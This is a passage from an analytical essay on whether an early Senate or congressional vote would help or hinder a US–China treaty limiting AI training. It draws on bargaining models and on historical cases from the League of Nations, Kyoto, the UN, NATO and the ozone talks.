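| None | The ambitious deal, which fails 40% of the time | 4.2 |
| Truthful | Whichever deal will pass | 5.8 |
| Willing members always vote no, and the negotiator believes them | The modest deal | 4 |
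| Only the modest terms allowed, and China needs more | Nothing | 0 |

It also matters that the two governments get only one attempt, because early information is most valuable when a rejection would end the talks for good. If they could reopen the talks after a rejection and still reach the modest deal, worth perhaps 3.5 after the delay, trying the ambitious deal first would be worth 5.6 without any early vote. A truthful early vote would then add only 0.2.

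### Will legislators tell the truth?

In Iida's 1996 model of two-level games, ratification fails because of incomplete information about what people at home would accept. Two countries divide a fixed sum, and each domestic voter has a minimum share that their country must get. Iida found that polling people before the talks can lead them to vote strategically, which tightens the limits on the negotiator. But Humphreys points out that Iida assumed sincere voting for most of the analysis. Iida's only example of strategic voting has a single strategic voter.

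Kibris (2010), in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure*, lets legislators misrepresent what they want. Applied to the earlier scale of strictness, where 0 means no limit on AI training and 10 means a complete halt, the model has a foreign government that wants 10 and a home government that wants 5. A decisive group of legislators prefers some limit between 0 and 5, but only the group knows which. As before, it will accept any limit up to twice the one it prefers. The group first makes a public statement, then the two governments bargain, and finally the group accepts or rejects the result.

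A group might prefer a limit of 2 and accept up to 4. If it says so truthfully, the governments sign at 4, which the group likes no better than having no limit. If it claims to prefer 1 and the governments believe it, they sign at 2, the limit it wants. Any group that prefers less than 5 has a similar reason to understate its preferred limit.

Both governments understand this, so they reach the same agreement they would have reached without the statement. If the home government is indifferent to risk, they agree on a limit of 5, which the legislature rejects half the time. A more cautious home government signs a looser limit, but the risk of rejection never falls below a third. Reluctant legislators therefore prefer a cautious home government. Kibris proved that statements carry no information when the home government is indifferent to risk, but relied partly on a computer search to extend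 the result to cautious governments.

In the two-deal example, a negotiator who reasons this way ignores the early no, tries for the ambitious deal and gets 4.2 again. The early vote changes the result, and makes it worse, only if the negotiator takes it at face value.

This result is bleak partly because Kibris assumes that the decisive legislators always want less cooperation than their government does. Kibris adapts a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which an informed party can usually convey a rough range if its interests are close enough to the listener's. Senators who broadly share the president's aims might therefore credibly reveal whether they favour a loose or a strict limit, even if nobody would believe an exact number from them.

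Legislators also deal with the same president on many subjects, so if a senator bluffs about one agreement, the White House may ignore that senator's next warning. Kibris models a single agreement, so the model leaves out this risk.

Lying might also hurt legislators immediately. Kibris assumes that resolutions, straw polls, hearings and floor speeches carry no penalty, but sketches another version in which a strong declaration hurts willing legislators more than reluctant ones. In that version, some outcomes reveal what the legislators want and others don't, and Kibris leaves open which to expect. A recorded vote could work this way if a senator whose voters fear AI would lose support by opposing a limit, while one whose state depends on data centres would not. Kibris doubts that such penalties usually differ enough between members to separate sincere opponents from bluffers.

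Even an honest early vote can mislead if it covers only part of the question. On 6 February 2003, the Turkish parliament allowed American advance teams to prepare airports and seaports for a possible invasion of Iraq. On 1 March, it rejected the agreement to let 62,000 American troops through, while ships carrying 35,000 soldiers waited off the coast. Turkey's chief negotiator later wrote that the February vote had given both sides false expectations. Similarly, a Senate vote for talks on AI safety might be a poor guide to whether senators would accept Chinese inspectors.

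The other country also learns from a public vote, and it may use the information against the negotiator. Suppose China wants a limit of 9, can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and thinks the Senate's ceiling is equally likely to be 6.7 or 9. If it asks for 9, it has a 50% chance of getting nothing, so it offers 6.7. Once an early vote shows that senators would accept 9, China can ask for 9 without that risk. An American government that wanted 5 would have done better if the Senate had not voted early.

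### What does a vote commit its members to?

An early vote may also change how members vote later. Senators who have publicly supported an ambitious AI agreement may not want to explain why they switched. If this raises the agreement's chance of passing from 60% to 80%, its average value rises from 4.2 to 5.6. An early no can have the opposite effect, because members who have taken a stand against an agreement may reject terms they would otherwise have accepted.

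The higher chance of approval can matter even more to the other country than to the negotiator. China might refuse to make the concessions in the ambitious deal unless it saw at least a 75% chance that the United States would carry out its side. In that case, China would offer only the modest deal at 60% but the ambitious one at 80%.

In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin expects regular legislative participation to make a government's international promises more credible and cooperation deeper. Her reason is that a promise is worth little abroad unless the country carries it out, and in a democracy that nearly always involves the legislature. According to Alm and Burkhart's review of the book, she sees the relationship between the executive and the legislature as an exchange from which both can gain, even while they compete.

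Martin also expects legislatures to seek a more formal role when they disagree more with the executive, and doubts that executives can avoid legislative influence by choosing a different kind of agreement. A legislature that seems inactive may still have influence that a count of the measures it blocked would miss, because the executive has already adjusted its plans to what members would accept.

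Her evidence comes from American executive agreements, economic sanctions and food aid, and from European parliaments. American attempts to use food aid in ways that required a long-term commitment generally failed without support from Congress. European countries whose parliaments took an early and active part in negotiations carried out what they had agreed at a much higher rate, and a detailed study of Denmark supported the pattern.

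Martin's work is the best evidence here for involving legislators early, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an early vote. She studied participation through established procedures, which gives legislators repeated chances to learn about the talks and influence them, while a single resolution passed before negotiations gives them only one. Countries with active parliaments may also have better administrations or more agreement about policy, either of which could improve their record. Alm and Burkhart note that she relied heavily on data other researchers had collected and did not examine environmental agreements. Those might have been more comparable to a shared limit on AI.

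Commitment can leave both countries worse off when each uses it to demand more. Suppose two governments are dividing benefits worth 10, and each can first promise its public that it will get 7. If only one makes that promise, the other accepts 3. If both do, neither can keep the promise, so they split the benefits equally and each loses 1 for breaking its word.

| Public promises | First government | Second government |
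|---|---|---|
| Neither government | 5 | 5 |
| First government only | 7 | 3 |
| Second government only | 3 | 7 |
| Both governments | 4 | 4 |

Each government does better by making the promise, whatever the other one does, so both make it and each ends up with 4 when it could have had 5. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar described this kind of trap in a 2005 model of public commitments before negotiations. It arises when both negotiators would face similar penalties at home for breaking their promises. They can still reach an agreement, but both would have done better if neither had made a promise.

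The outcome can be worse in a later model of international crises. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2009) assumes that each side knows exactly what the other wants, so a public commitment reveals nothing and serves only to gain leverage. When both sides commit in this way, war becomes possible, and the equivalent in AI talks would be a breakdown. In the table above, if breaking a promise subtracted 6 instead of 1, a government that compromised at 5 would end up with −1, so it would rather have no agreement.

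The two Tarar and Leventoğlu models concern promises by leaders, whereas an early vote mainly commits legislators. A president who never endorsed the Senate's position might suffer little political harm from giving it up, but would still have to get the agreement past the senators who hold it. The risk of a breakdown also depends on China making a rigid public promise of its own. Xi Jinping could declare that no foreign inspector will ever enter a Chinese data centre, although outsiders would struggle to judge how much breaking that promise would harm him. If it would harm him little, the Senate's commitment is more likely to win a concession than to cause a breakdown.

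The models provide a reason for keeping talks secret, and a public vote makes secrecy harder. A resolution could still avoid some of the danger by committing senators to an aim rather than to specific terms. For example, negotiators would have many ways to satisfy "any agreement must allow effective verification" but almost none to satisfy "no inspector may enter an American data centre".

### How much authority should the vote give?

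A law passed before the talks can remove the risk that legislators later reject a deal, as well as indicate how they are likely to vote. If it authorised the ambitious deal, that deal would be worth the full 7, provided that China accepted it and Congress did not repeal the law.

The limits in such a law can also strengthen the negotiator. In a passage that Humphreys quotes, Schelling says that when an executive negotiates under a law and Congress plainly won't reconvene in time to change it, the executive has "a firm position that is visible to its negotiating partners". According to König and Slapin, the conventional view of EU treaty-making is that national parliaments cannot tie their governments' hands, because they can only veto a finished treaty. A law passed beforehand would give a legislature a way to tie the government's hands.

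The same law can exclude an agreement that would have passed. Suppose China will accept only the ambitious deal. If Congress has a 60% chance of approving that deal, whether it votes before the talks or on the finished text, the average value is 4.2 either way. Voting early only means that any rejection comes before the governments spend months on talks. But if Congress authorises only the modest deal when it would have approved the ambitious one as a finished text, the early vote prevents an agreement. Members might well be more cautious before they have seen China's concessions.

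Some recent economic theory bears on how wide the limits should be. In *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy Making*, Heese (2026) studies votes in which many people answer one yes-or-no question and the result narrows a decision-maker's options without picking one. Each voter has a little private information about whether a high level of some policy would be worth its cost.

In one example, the decision-maker may choose a high level only if more than 85% vote for it. The high level is best, but only about 60% of voters have information that points to it. If everyone votes honestly, the decision-maker learns that the high level is best but isn't allowed to choose it. Voters may also vote against their own information. If many of them think the decision-maker is too timid, they may vote for the high level just to rule out a low one.

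Heese compares the voting rules by their worst results and finds that the best ones let voters block or permit a single extreme option and leave the other choices open. For an AI agreement, Congress could vote on whether the president may accept a complete halt to training, and leave the strictness of any lesser limit to the talks. A simple-majority vote on whether to depart from the status quo at all also does well in the model. Under that rule, Congress could authorise some limit without choosing a number.

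Heese's main model assumes a very large group whose members would agree if they all knew the facts, although an extension allows for conflicting interests. The Senate has only 100 members, who disagree about more than facts, and the model contains no foreign government that might refuse the chosen policy. The model supports leaving room for negotiation, but it can't show how much room an agreement with China would need.

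### When only one country has an independent legislature

In Kibris's model, the foreign government is certain of approval at home, while the home government depends on legislators whose preferences it doesn't know. The American-Chinese talks are similar in this important respect, because China's leadership can be far more confident of winning approval from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress than an American president can be of winning it from the Senate.

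The model fits less well as the gap between the early statement and the final vote grows, because it assumes that the same legislators make both. The senators elected in November 2026 take their seats in January 2027, and another election follows in 2028. Kibris, discussing Milner and Rosendorff's work, notes that an election before ratification can make an early message useless. Even if every senator voted honestly, a resolution passed this December would be weak evidence of how the Senate would vote on a treaty that reached it in 2029.

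Martin's theory concerns established democracies, so it applies only to the American side of an agreement between the United States and China. Involving Congress early could give China more reason to trust an American promise. A vote by China's legislature would add little to the credibility of a Chinese promise, because that legislature can't realistically refuse its leaders. Senators would still have doubts about Chinese compliance, and inspections might do more to reduce them than such a vote.

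Kibris's other main assumption is that the decisive legislators want a looser limit than their government does. This is less certain under the current president. Trump is reluctant to slow AI development, so some members of Congress may already want stricter limits than he does. They would have no reason to understate what they would accept from him, though their votes might not be the deciding ones.

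How much an early vote reveals depends partly on the form of the agreement. In the earlier example, where the government wanted 5, the legislator whose vote decides the outcome under a two-thirds rule prefers about 3.3, and so has a reason to understate that preference. Under a simple majority, the deciding legislator prefers 5, the same as the government, and has no reason to mislead it. (Both might still want to mislead China, which sees the same vote.) If real preferences are similar, an early vote will tell a president more about the prospects of a congressional-executive agreement than about those of a treaty.

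## Have early votes blocked agreements?

In theory, an early vote can prevent an agreement by ruling out terms that legislators would later have accepted. The two American cases that people usually cite don't show that this has happened. Senators announced their objections to the League of Nations in 1919, and to what became the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1997, while the president was still negotiating, and the United States joined neither. But senators who object early will often object late as well, so they might have opposed both agreements even if they had waited.

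### A test of blocking

To judge an early vote, we have to compare what happened with what would probably have happened without it. The vote may have led negotiators to change the terms to satisfy legislators. It may have blocked an agreement that would otherwise have passed, or it may only have shown that the agreement was already certain to fail.

An early vote therefore blocks an agreement only if there were terms that the other countries would have accepted and that the legislature would have approved had it not voted early. In the earlier worked example, the Senate would approve limits on AI training up to a strictness of 6.7. If China insists on at least 7, no agreement is possible, with or without a Senate resolution against 7. If China would settle for 6, an agreement is possible, but a resolution that commits senators to reject anything above 5 blocks it unless China responds by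 accepting 5, in which case the early vote has changed the terms.

The evidence on whether an early vote blocked an agreement is indirect, because nobody can rerun the negotiation without the vote. It includes what the negotiators did after the vote, what legislators had opposed before it, and how those legislators later voted on related questions.

### The Berlin Mandate and the Senate's reply

In 1992, governments agreed on a framework convention on climate change with voluntary goals for limiting greenhouse gases. Most countries, including the United States, did too little to meet them. In April 1995 the convention's members met in Berlin and agreed to negotiate stronger commitments by 1997. Under this Berlin Mandate, only industrialised countries would take on new commitments, according to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996). China, India, Mexico and South Korea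 were exempt because the convention counted them as developing countries.

Members of a House committee asked in March for assurances that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out major emitters, but American negotiators still accepted the mandate. *Why the United States did not become a party* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010) traces the idea of a Senate resolution to lawmakers' anger at being ignored. The dispute worsened in July 1996, when the State Department first called for legally binding targets.

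On 25 July 1997 the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, with five senators absent. It was not legally binding. In it, senators declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement in either of two cases:

- The agreement set new limits for industrialised countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period.
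- The agreement would seriously harm the American economy.

They also wanted any agreement sent to the Senate to come with an analysis of its costs and the laws it would require.

The resolution's two sponsors had different aims. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), the Republican Chuck Hagel doubted that global warming was a problem at all. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, believed that it was and wanted every large emitter to act, though he said the first steps could be modest. John Kerry voted for the resolution after deciding that a developing country could take five extra years or longer to reach a goal and still be acting "within the same compliance period". He wanted countries to be able to trade emission allowances, while Hagel opposed any such trading.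 The resolution didn't define serious harm.

President Bill Clinton could therefore learn very little from the unanimous vote about which climate treaty the Senate would approve, except that senators rejected the Berlin exemption. Byrd added that a promise by developing countries to negotiate later would be "simply unacceptable".

### What American negotiators did next

The resolution changed the administration's plans within weeks. *Kyoto Redux* (Wampler, 2009) summarises declassified memos from that autumn. By early September, officials from the White House, the State Department and the Treasury had concluded that, largely because of the resolution, the American proposal on developing countries no longer went far enough. They also thought it was too late to replace the proposal and still reach an agreement in Kyoto in December.

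They decided that American negotiators would first ask developing countries for specific commitments, expecting a refusal, and then propose a new round of talks on the same commitments. The president would not seek ratification of the Kyoto agreement until that round succeeded. This plan resembled the later negotiation that Byrd had ruled out, except that the United States would not be bound in the meantime.

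Clinton's advisers also disagreed about America's own target. Treasury officials argued that returning to 1990 emission levels by 2010 would cost at least three times as much as doing so by 2040, and that the choice would make almost no difference to the climate. State Department officials thought other governments would not find anything weaker than 1990 levels by 2010 credible. The European Union was asking for 15% below 1990 levels by 2010. The American delegation went to Kyoto with a target close to the State Department's.

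| Issue | What the United States sought | What the protocol contained |
|---|---|---|
| American emissions in 2008–2012 | Equal to 1990 levels | 7% below 1990 levels |
| Developing countries | Binding commitments, or a mandate to negotiate them | Neither |
| Ways to meet a target | Emissions trading and credit for projects abroad | Both |

The US delegation held out for 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore arrived in Kyoto and told it to be more flexible, according to Bang, Hovi and Sprinz in *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements*. It then accepted the deeper cut, but developing countries did not change their position. As The Foreign Service Journal (2017) describes it, the United States could either wreck the deal or accept it and hope to overcome the opposition at home later.

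The administration almost certainly knew about that opposition. In *Global Climate Change*, a speech to the Senate, Byrd (1998) named six senators who had attended the talks as part of a monitoring group that the resolution had recommended. Hagel chaired the group.

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. Clinton's officials planned to send it to the Senate only after important developing countries agreed to take part, according to talking points published by the National Security Archive. In November 1998 Argentina's president announced that his country would accept a voluntary target, but China and India did not follow. The United States signed the protocol within 24 hours of Argentina's announcement.

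About two years later, a speaker at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing complained that Clinton had signed a text that conflicted with the resolution and then refused to submit it. Before the November 2000 climate talks in The Hague, the State Department saw no realistic chance of a breakthrough on the subject, according to a memo to Clinton discussed by the Harvard Kennedy School. Clinton left office without submitting the protocol. In March 2001 George W. Bush rejected it, citing the 95–0 vote as one of his reasons.

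The Kyoto Protocol still took effect on 16 February 2005. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and Russia's ratification met the emissions requirement. At most, then, the Senate blocked American membership, not the agreement itself. An AI agreement between only the United States and China, however, could not continue without both countries.

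### Did the resolution keep the United States out?

The popular account is that the Senate's vote kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. The Clinton Library, for instance, says the United States did not ratify it because of the resolution. The vote did make it pointless for Clinton to submit the protocol, as Bang and colleagues argue, because 67 senators would have had to approve a text that did not meet a condition they had just endorsed.

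This explains why Clinton didn't ask for a final vote, but most of the evidence suggests that he would have lost one even if the Senate had stayed silent in July 1997. Before the Berlin Mandate existed, House members had already objected to leaving out large emitters. Senators from coal, oil, farming and manufacturing states expected the protocol to cost their constituents jobs, and the main federation of American trade unions shared that fear. In October 2003 the Senate also rejected a purely domestic limit on greenhouse gases, by 55 votes to 43. That bill had no exemption for China, so the 1997 resolution can't easily explain its defeat, although by then President George W. Bush also opposed such limits.

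The United States has failed to ratify other environmental agreements. Bang and colleagues count 11 major ones that presidents signed between 1989 and 2011 but that were still unratified. One of them, the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, stalled because it required changes to American law on pesticides and industrial chemicals that Congress didn't pass. Bang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the two-thirds rule, weak party discipline, delaying tactics in the Senate and the need for an implementing law. All of these would have affected Kyoto even without the resolution.

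The resolution might still have blocked a different treaty, one in which developing countries took on modest commitments. Byrd and Kerry said they could support something like this, and without the vote a few more senators might have been free to compromise. But China and its allies also had to agree, and they had refused even the weaker American proposals made before the resolution, so there was probably no treaty that both they and the Senate would have accepted.

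Some participants thought the vote came too late. A German interviewee told Hovi and colleagues that European delegations already faced strong public pressure to bring home an ambitious agreement. The September memos support this view, since American officials believed they had no time to change course. More importantly, developing countries had held a written exemption for two years. The Europeans gave the United States emissions trading, but they couldn't give the Senate commitments from China. If the Senate had passed the same resolution before Berlin, American negotiators could have refused the mandate. That might have produced better terms for the United States or no negotiations at all.

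In this respect, a Senate resolution on AI now would be better timed than Byrd-Hagel was. The United States and China have not yet agreed on what to negotiate, so neither would have to give up something it had already been promised.

The resolution also helped American negotiators less than one might expect from the Schelling conjecture. Byrd later described it as an effort to strengthen their position, and one German interviewee recalled the Americans using it to win concessions on emissions trading. Other interviewees hadn't taken it seriously. One thought that parliaments pass resolutions all the time and governments ignore them, and another said most delegations had believed a determined president could override the Senate. An American interviewee said the administration and Congress got along too poorly to coordinate such a strategy.

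Hovi and colleagues asked 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers to assess three explanations for why the United States stayed out. The idea that other delegations mistook the Senate's position for a bluff received considerable support. The idea that Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States received little. Slightly more interviewees favoured a third explanation, that the Clinton administration had already given up on the Senate and wanted an agreement that would make it look climate-friendly.

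This explanation was also the most disputed. Several interviewees insisted that Clinton and Gore cared about the climate, and pointed out that they kept looking for a version the Senate could ratify. The interviews took place about ten years after Kyoto, when everyone knew the outcome, and nobody from a developing country took part.

If the administration had given up on Senate approval, the resolution may have reduced the Senate's influence over the agreement, which neither Byrd nor Hagel wanted. A president who sees no chance of approval has little reason to adjust the text to please senators, and can instead sign whatever looks best to everyone else. The American target did move further from what the Senate wanted after the vote.

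By the opening test, Byrd-Hagel mainly signaled a defeat that was already very likely. It changed the administration's strategy but not the protocol's terms on developing countries. Its influence long outlasted the talks it was meant for. Biniaz writes in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel* that it influenced the climate policy of the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations, although it played no apparent part in later debates about whether to stay in the Paris Agreement, which the United States joined without a Senate vote.

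### The Round Robin of 1919

Senators objected to the League of Nations while its founding document, the Covenant, was still a draft. President Woodrow Wilson had brought the draft home from the Paris peace conference in February 1919. On 4 March, as the session of Congress ended, Republican senators led by Henry Cabot Lodge published a proposed resolution, later known as the Round Robin. Its signers said that the United States should not accept the League "in the form now proposed" and that the conference should make peace with Germany before discussing a league.

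The Round Robin was not strictly an early vote, because the Democrats prevented the Senate from voting on it. Lodge had expected this, and he responded by reading out the names of 37 senators and senators-elect who would have supported it. Two more soon added their names. The Senate had 96 members at the time, so 33 could block a treaty even if everyone voted. Wilson and every government in Paris could therefore see from the list that the draft could not pass as it stood.

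Wilson refused to separate the League from the peace. He said in New York that evening that he would tie the Covenant to the treaty so closely that nobody could cut it out. But he also went back to Paris and won four changes that American critics had asked for:

- A member could leave the League on two years' notice.
- The League could not intervene in disputes over purely domestic matters, such as immigration.
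- A member could refuse to govern a former enemy colony on the League's behalf.
- The Covenant would not affect the Monroe Doctrine, under which the United States opposed European interference in the Americas.

These changes weakened Wilson's position on other matters, because he now needed favours from the governments he was bargaining with. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, withheld support for the Monroe Doctrine clause while he sought limits on American naval building. This resembles the case in Humphreys's model where a ratifier's demands help the other country.

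Wilson did not remove Article 10, in which members promised to protect each other's territory and independence from outside attack. Many Republicans feared that it would commit American troops to foreign wars without a decision by Congress.

### The final votes on the League

Wilson presented the treaty to the Senate in July 1919. Republicans had a majority of two, and their leader, Lodge, also chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The debate ran for months. Owen, a Democratic senator, replied on 30 August to a speech Lodge had given on 12 August (Owen 1919, *The League of Nations*).

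Opponents of the League first tried to amend the treaty's text. On 27 October the Senate narrowly rejected an amendment that would have given the United States as many votes in the League as any member had together with its self-governing dominions. The result was 38 to 40, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 54*, part of a database of congressional votes. (The British Empire had six votes in the League.)

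Senators also rejected some extreme reservations. Robert La Follette, a Republican who opposed the League, proposed one that gave notice that the United States would leave after five years unless every member had renounced war, except to put down a revolt or repel an invasion. It lost by 13 votes to 58 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 120*).

Lodge's reservations won a majority. The main one provided that the United States would have no duty to defend another country under Article 10 unless Congress approved in that particular case. The resolution of ratification, reproduced in Lodge (1919), in *The Senate and the League of Nations*, also required at least three of the four main allies to accept the reservations in an exchange of notes.

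Wilson told Democratic senators to vote against the treaty with Lodge's reservations, writing that Lodge's resolution amounted to the treaty's "nullification". On 19 November most Democrats did so. They and the "irreconcilables", a group of mostly Republican senators who opposed the League on any terms, defeated the treaty with reservations. Republicans then defeated a version without reservations.

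| Date | Version of the treaty | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 |
| 19 March 1920 | With revised reservations | 49 | 35 |

In the third vote, 84 senators voted, so the treaty needed 56 votes, and it fell seven short. Of the 35 senators who voted no, 23 were Democrats, and many of them preferred the League with reservations to no League. If seven of the 23 had ignored Wilson and voted yes, the Senate would have consented. The League had already begun work in January without the United States, which never joined.

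### Did the Round Robin block the League?

The Round Robin clearly helped change the terms. Wilson had resisted reopening the Covenant. He reopened it only after it became obvious that he lacked the votes, though he was also acting on advice from Republicans who supported the League, such as former president William Howard Taft.

It is much harder to argue that the Round Robin stopped an agreement that would otherwise have passed. If signing had committed the 39 Republicans to reject the League, they would have voted against every version. In November, however, only 13 Republicans voted against the version of the treaty with reservations and one was absent, so at least 25 of the signers voted for it. They had objected to the League "in the form now proposed", so they could support a different form without contradicting themselves.

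The treaty's defeat was not already certain when the Round Robin appeared. Some senators would have opposed any league. Johnson, in *Progressivism and the Law, II*, cites Asle Gronna, who thought the League unconstitutionally infringed Congress's authority. But these irreconcilables were too few to stop the treaty alone. In March 1920 only 12 Republicans voted no, and the treaty would have passed easily if the Democrats had joined the other Republicans.

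The allies probably would not have been an obstacle either. Viscount Grey, who had been Britain's special ambassador in Washington, argued publicly in January 1920 that the allies should accept American membership with reservations. By March, Lodge's side had also dropped its demand for an exchange of notes, so the allies would only have needed to refrain from objecting. Wilson still had to agree, because he could have refused to ratify even if the Senate had consented.

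The Round Robin may have contributed indirectly to the treaty's defeat by making the quarrel public so early. Wilson responded by publicly promising to tie the League to the peace treaty, and after winning four changes in Paris he could reasonably feel he had met the senators' objections. Lodge then proposed 14 reservations. But Wilson and Lodge already disliked and distrusted each other, and they disagreed about whether the United States should promise in advance to defend other countries. They would have had to face that question in any final vote on Article 10, even if no one had signed the Round Robin in March.

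## Have early votes helped agreements?

The United States joined the United Nations, the North Atlantic Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer after early votes in favour of each. This record is better than the League and Kyoto suggest, but it doesn't prove that the votes helped. An early vote helps only if the agreement would otherwise have failed or had worse terms, and senators who want an agreement at the start will often still want it at the end. Early support doesn't always last, though. In 1992 Congress set a date for ending American nuclear tests, but in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty that would have banned them permanently.

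### The resolutions of 1943 and the United Nations

By 1943 members of Congress had introduced about a dozen proposals on how the United States should help keep the peace after the war. The one that caught on came from J. William Fulbright, a first-term Democrat in the House. It was about 50 words long, and a committee of 14 Democrats and 11 Republicans approved it unanimously in June, according to Time's *Postwar Catalyst*.

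The full House passed the resolution on 21 September by 360 votes to 29. In the final text, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Resolution Calling For An International Peace Organization* (1943), the House favoured creating "international machinery" strong enough to secure a lasting peace. It also favoured American participation "through its constitutional processes", a phrase missing from the committee's version in June. The added phrase let members support joining an organisation while keeping their say over how the country would join.

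Some of the support was shallow. *U.S.A. and World Peace*, a New Zealand press report (Papers Past), cites a New York newspaper's view that many isolationist members voted yes reluctantly because public opinion was so strong. *The Fulbright and Connally Resolutions* (Fascinating Politics, 2026) recounts that one opponent, Representative Smith, argued that the House was taking over a duty the Constitution gives only to the Senate.

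The Senate, meanwhile, "wriggled and stalled", in the words of Time's *Default*. Tom Connally, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to sound out America's main allies first. Other leading senators wanted to wait for the outcome of a foreign ministers' conference in Moscow, according to Papers Past's *Post-War Policy*. The conference ended on 30 October with a declaration in favour of a general international organisation. Senators added language from the declaration to a resolution by Connally and passed it on 5 November by 85 votes to 5. They supported joining an international authority with power to prevent aggression, and specified that any treaty to do so would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

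Connally called his resolution a "framework" that the treaty's makers could fill in. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1943) observed that Americans who wanted their country to lead found the resolution insubstantial, although it went far enough to disturb confirmed isolationists. Negotiators learned from it that the Senate would probably accept membership, but not whether senators would accept a veto for the great powers or a duty to supply troops. President Franklin Roosevelt addressed this gap by putting Connally and a leading Republican senator, Arthur Vandenberg, on the delegation that negotiated the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945.

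The question of troops was still open when the Charter reached the Senate. Under Article 43, countries would make separate agreements to provide forces to the Security Council, and senators disagreed about who in the United States would approve them. Many thought that either a treaty or a majority of both houses would do, according to a message from President Harry Truman in the Congressional Record (1945). Truman sent it from the Potsdam conference on 27 July, and promised to bring any such agreement to both houses. The next day the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. (No country has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.)

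The Charter needed 61 of the 91 votes cast and would have passed even if 28 of its supporters had voted no, so the resolutions of 1943 are unlikely to have decided the outcome. Other governments remembered that the United States had designed the League and then stayed out, so the Senate's 1943 vote may have helped by giving them some reason to plan on American membership this time. Papers Past's *Post-War Security* carried the news of the vote under the heading "Mistake of 1919 corrected". But Britain, the Soviet Union and China had committed themselves to a new organisation in the Moscow declaration before the Senate voted.

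### The Vandenberg resolution and the North Atlantic Treaty

In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg promised to defend one another, and they wanted the United States to promise to defend them too. Truman was a Democrat, but Republicans controlled the Senate, and Vandenberg chaired its Foreign Relations Committee. Many people also expected a Republican to win the presidency that November. European governments therefore needed to know what Republicans would support as well as what Truman wanted.

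The Senate Foreign Relations Committee discussed the Vandenberg Resolution in closed session on four days in May and June 1948, according to the catalogue entry for the committee's *Vandenberg Resolution and the North Atlantic Treaty*. The Senate passed it on 11 June, by a vote usually given as 64 to 4. The resolution lists six objectives for the president to pursue within the UN Charter (U.S. Senate, 1948). Three concern the UN itself, such as limiting the use of the veto. The other three opened the way to an alliance. They were to support the growth of regional defence arrangements, to associate the United States with those that rested on "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid" and affected American security, and to make clear that the country would use its right of self-defence against an attack affecting its security.

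Treaty talks began in Washington the following month. The treaty that twelve countries signed on 4 April 1949 follows the resolution closely in three places.

| Resolution of June 1948 | Treaty of April 1949 |
|---|---|
| Arrangements must rest on "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid" | Article 3 uses the same words for how members will build up their ability to resist an attack |
| The United States should be ready to use its right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter | Article 5 cites Article 51 as the basis for helping a member under attack |
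| The United States should join "by constitutional process" | Article 11 requires members to carry out the treaty under their own "constitutional processes" |

The reference to self-help made clear to the Europeans that they would have to rearm and could not rely on American forces alone. The reference to constitutional process mattered more. The allies wanted the United States to enter a war automatically if the Soviet Union attacked them, while senators wanted Congress to keep the power to decide. Under Article 5, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member takes "such action as it deems necessary".

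Lodge's main reservation in 1919 protected the same power of Congress, but he tried to attach it to a finished text. In 1949 the signed treaty already included the protection, so senators had less reason to add their own conditions. They still debated the war powers of Congress, the meaning of Article 5 and a linked plan for military aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of the North Atlantic Treaty and Subsequent Accessions*. They also rejected three proposed reservations. On 21 July the Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13, 18 more than it needed. Senator Robert Taft, a Republican, objected to "arming Western Europe at American expense", according to History Today's *The Founding of NATO*.

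By then the Democrats controlled the Senate again and Connally chaired the committee. The change did little harm to the treaty, because he and Vandenberg both spoke in favor of it.

Of the three successful cases, this one has the clearest link between the wording of an early vote and the wording of the agreement. But senators could also press for changes to the text in February and March 1949, when the committee discussed the treaty in closed session before anyone had signed it. The Soviet Union began its blockade of West Berlin less than two weeks after the resolution passed, and fear of a Soviet attack might have persuaded many senators to support the treaty without any earlier vote.

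### The ozone resolution of 1987

The early vote in favour of an ozone agreement came during the talks, while the American government was divided over what to seek. In November 1986 the State Department had authorised its negotiators to pursue deep cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators, foams and solvents that damage the ozone layer. By April 1987 the talks had produced a draft with a freeze on CFCs, a cut of 20% and a possible further cut of 30%. But the Interior Department and the White House science office opposed the further cut, and some officials questioned the science. Senators had heard about the dispute. The index entry for *Ozone* in the Congressional Record lists newspaper articles about an American retreat that entered the Senate's record on 19 May.

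The Senate passed its resolution on 5 June 1987 by 80 votes to 2. Senators wanted American negotiators to seek a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50% in ozone-depleting chemicals, and the elimination of nearly all of them. This summary comes from *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), a memo the chief American negotiator wrote four days after the vote to prepare the deputy secretary of state for a meeting of the cabinet-level council reviewing the American position.

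Benedick used the vote as one of several arguments against weakening that position. Bills in both houses would have cut American use of the chemicals by up to 95%, whatever other countries did. A court case could also force the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate even if other countries did not. American companies would then face limits that their foreign competitors escaped, which the memo calls the worst possible outcome for industry. In two-level game terms, Congress and the courts had made having no agreement worse, even for people who disliked regulation.

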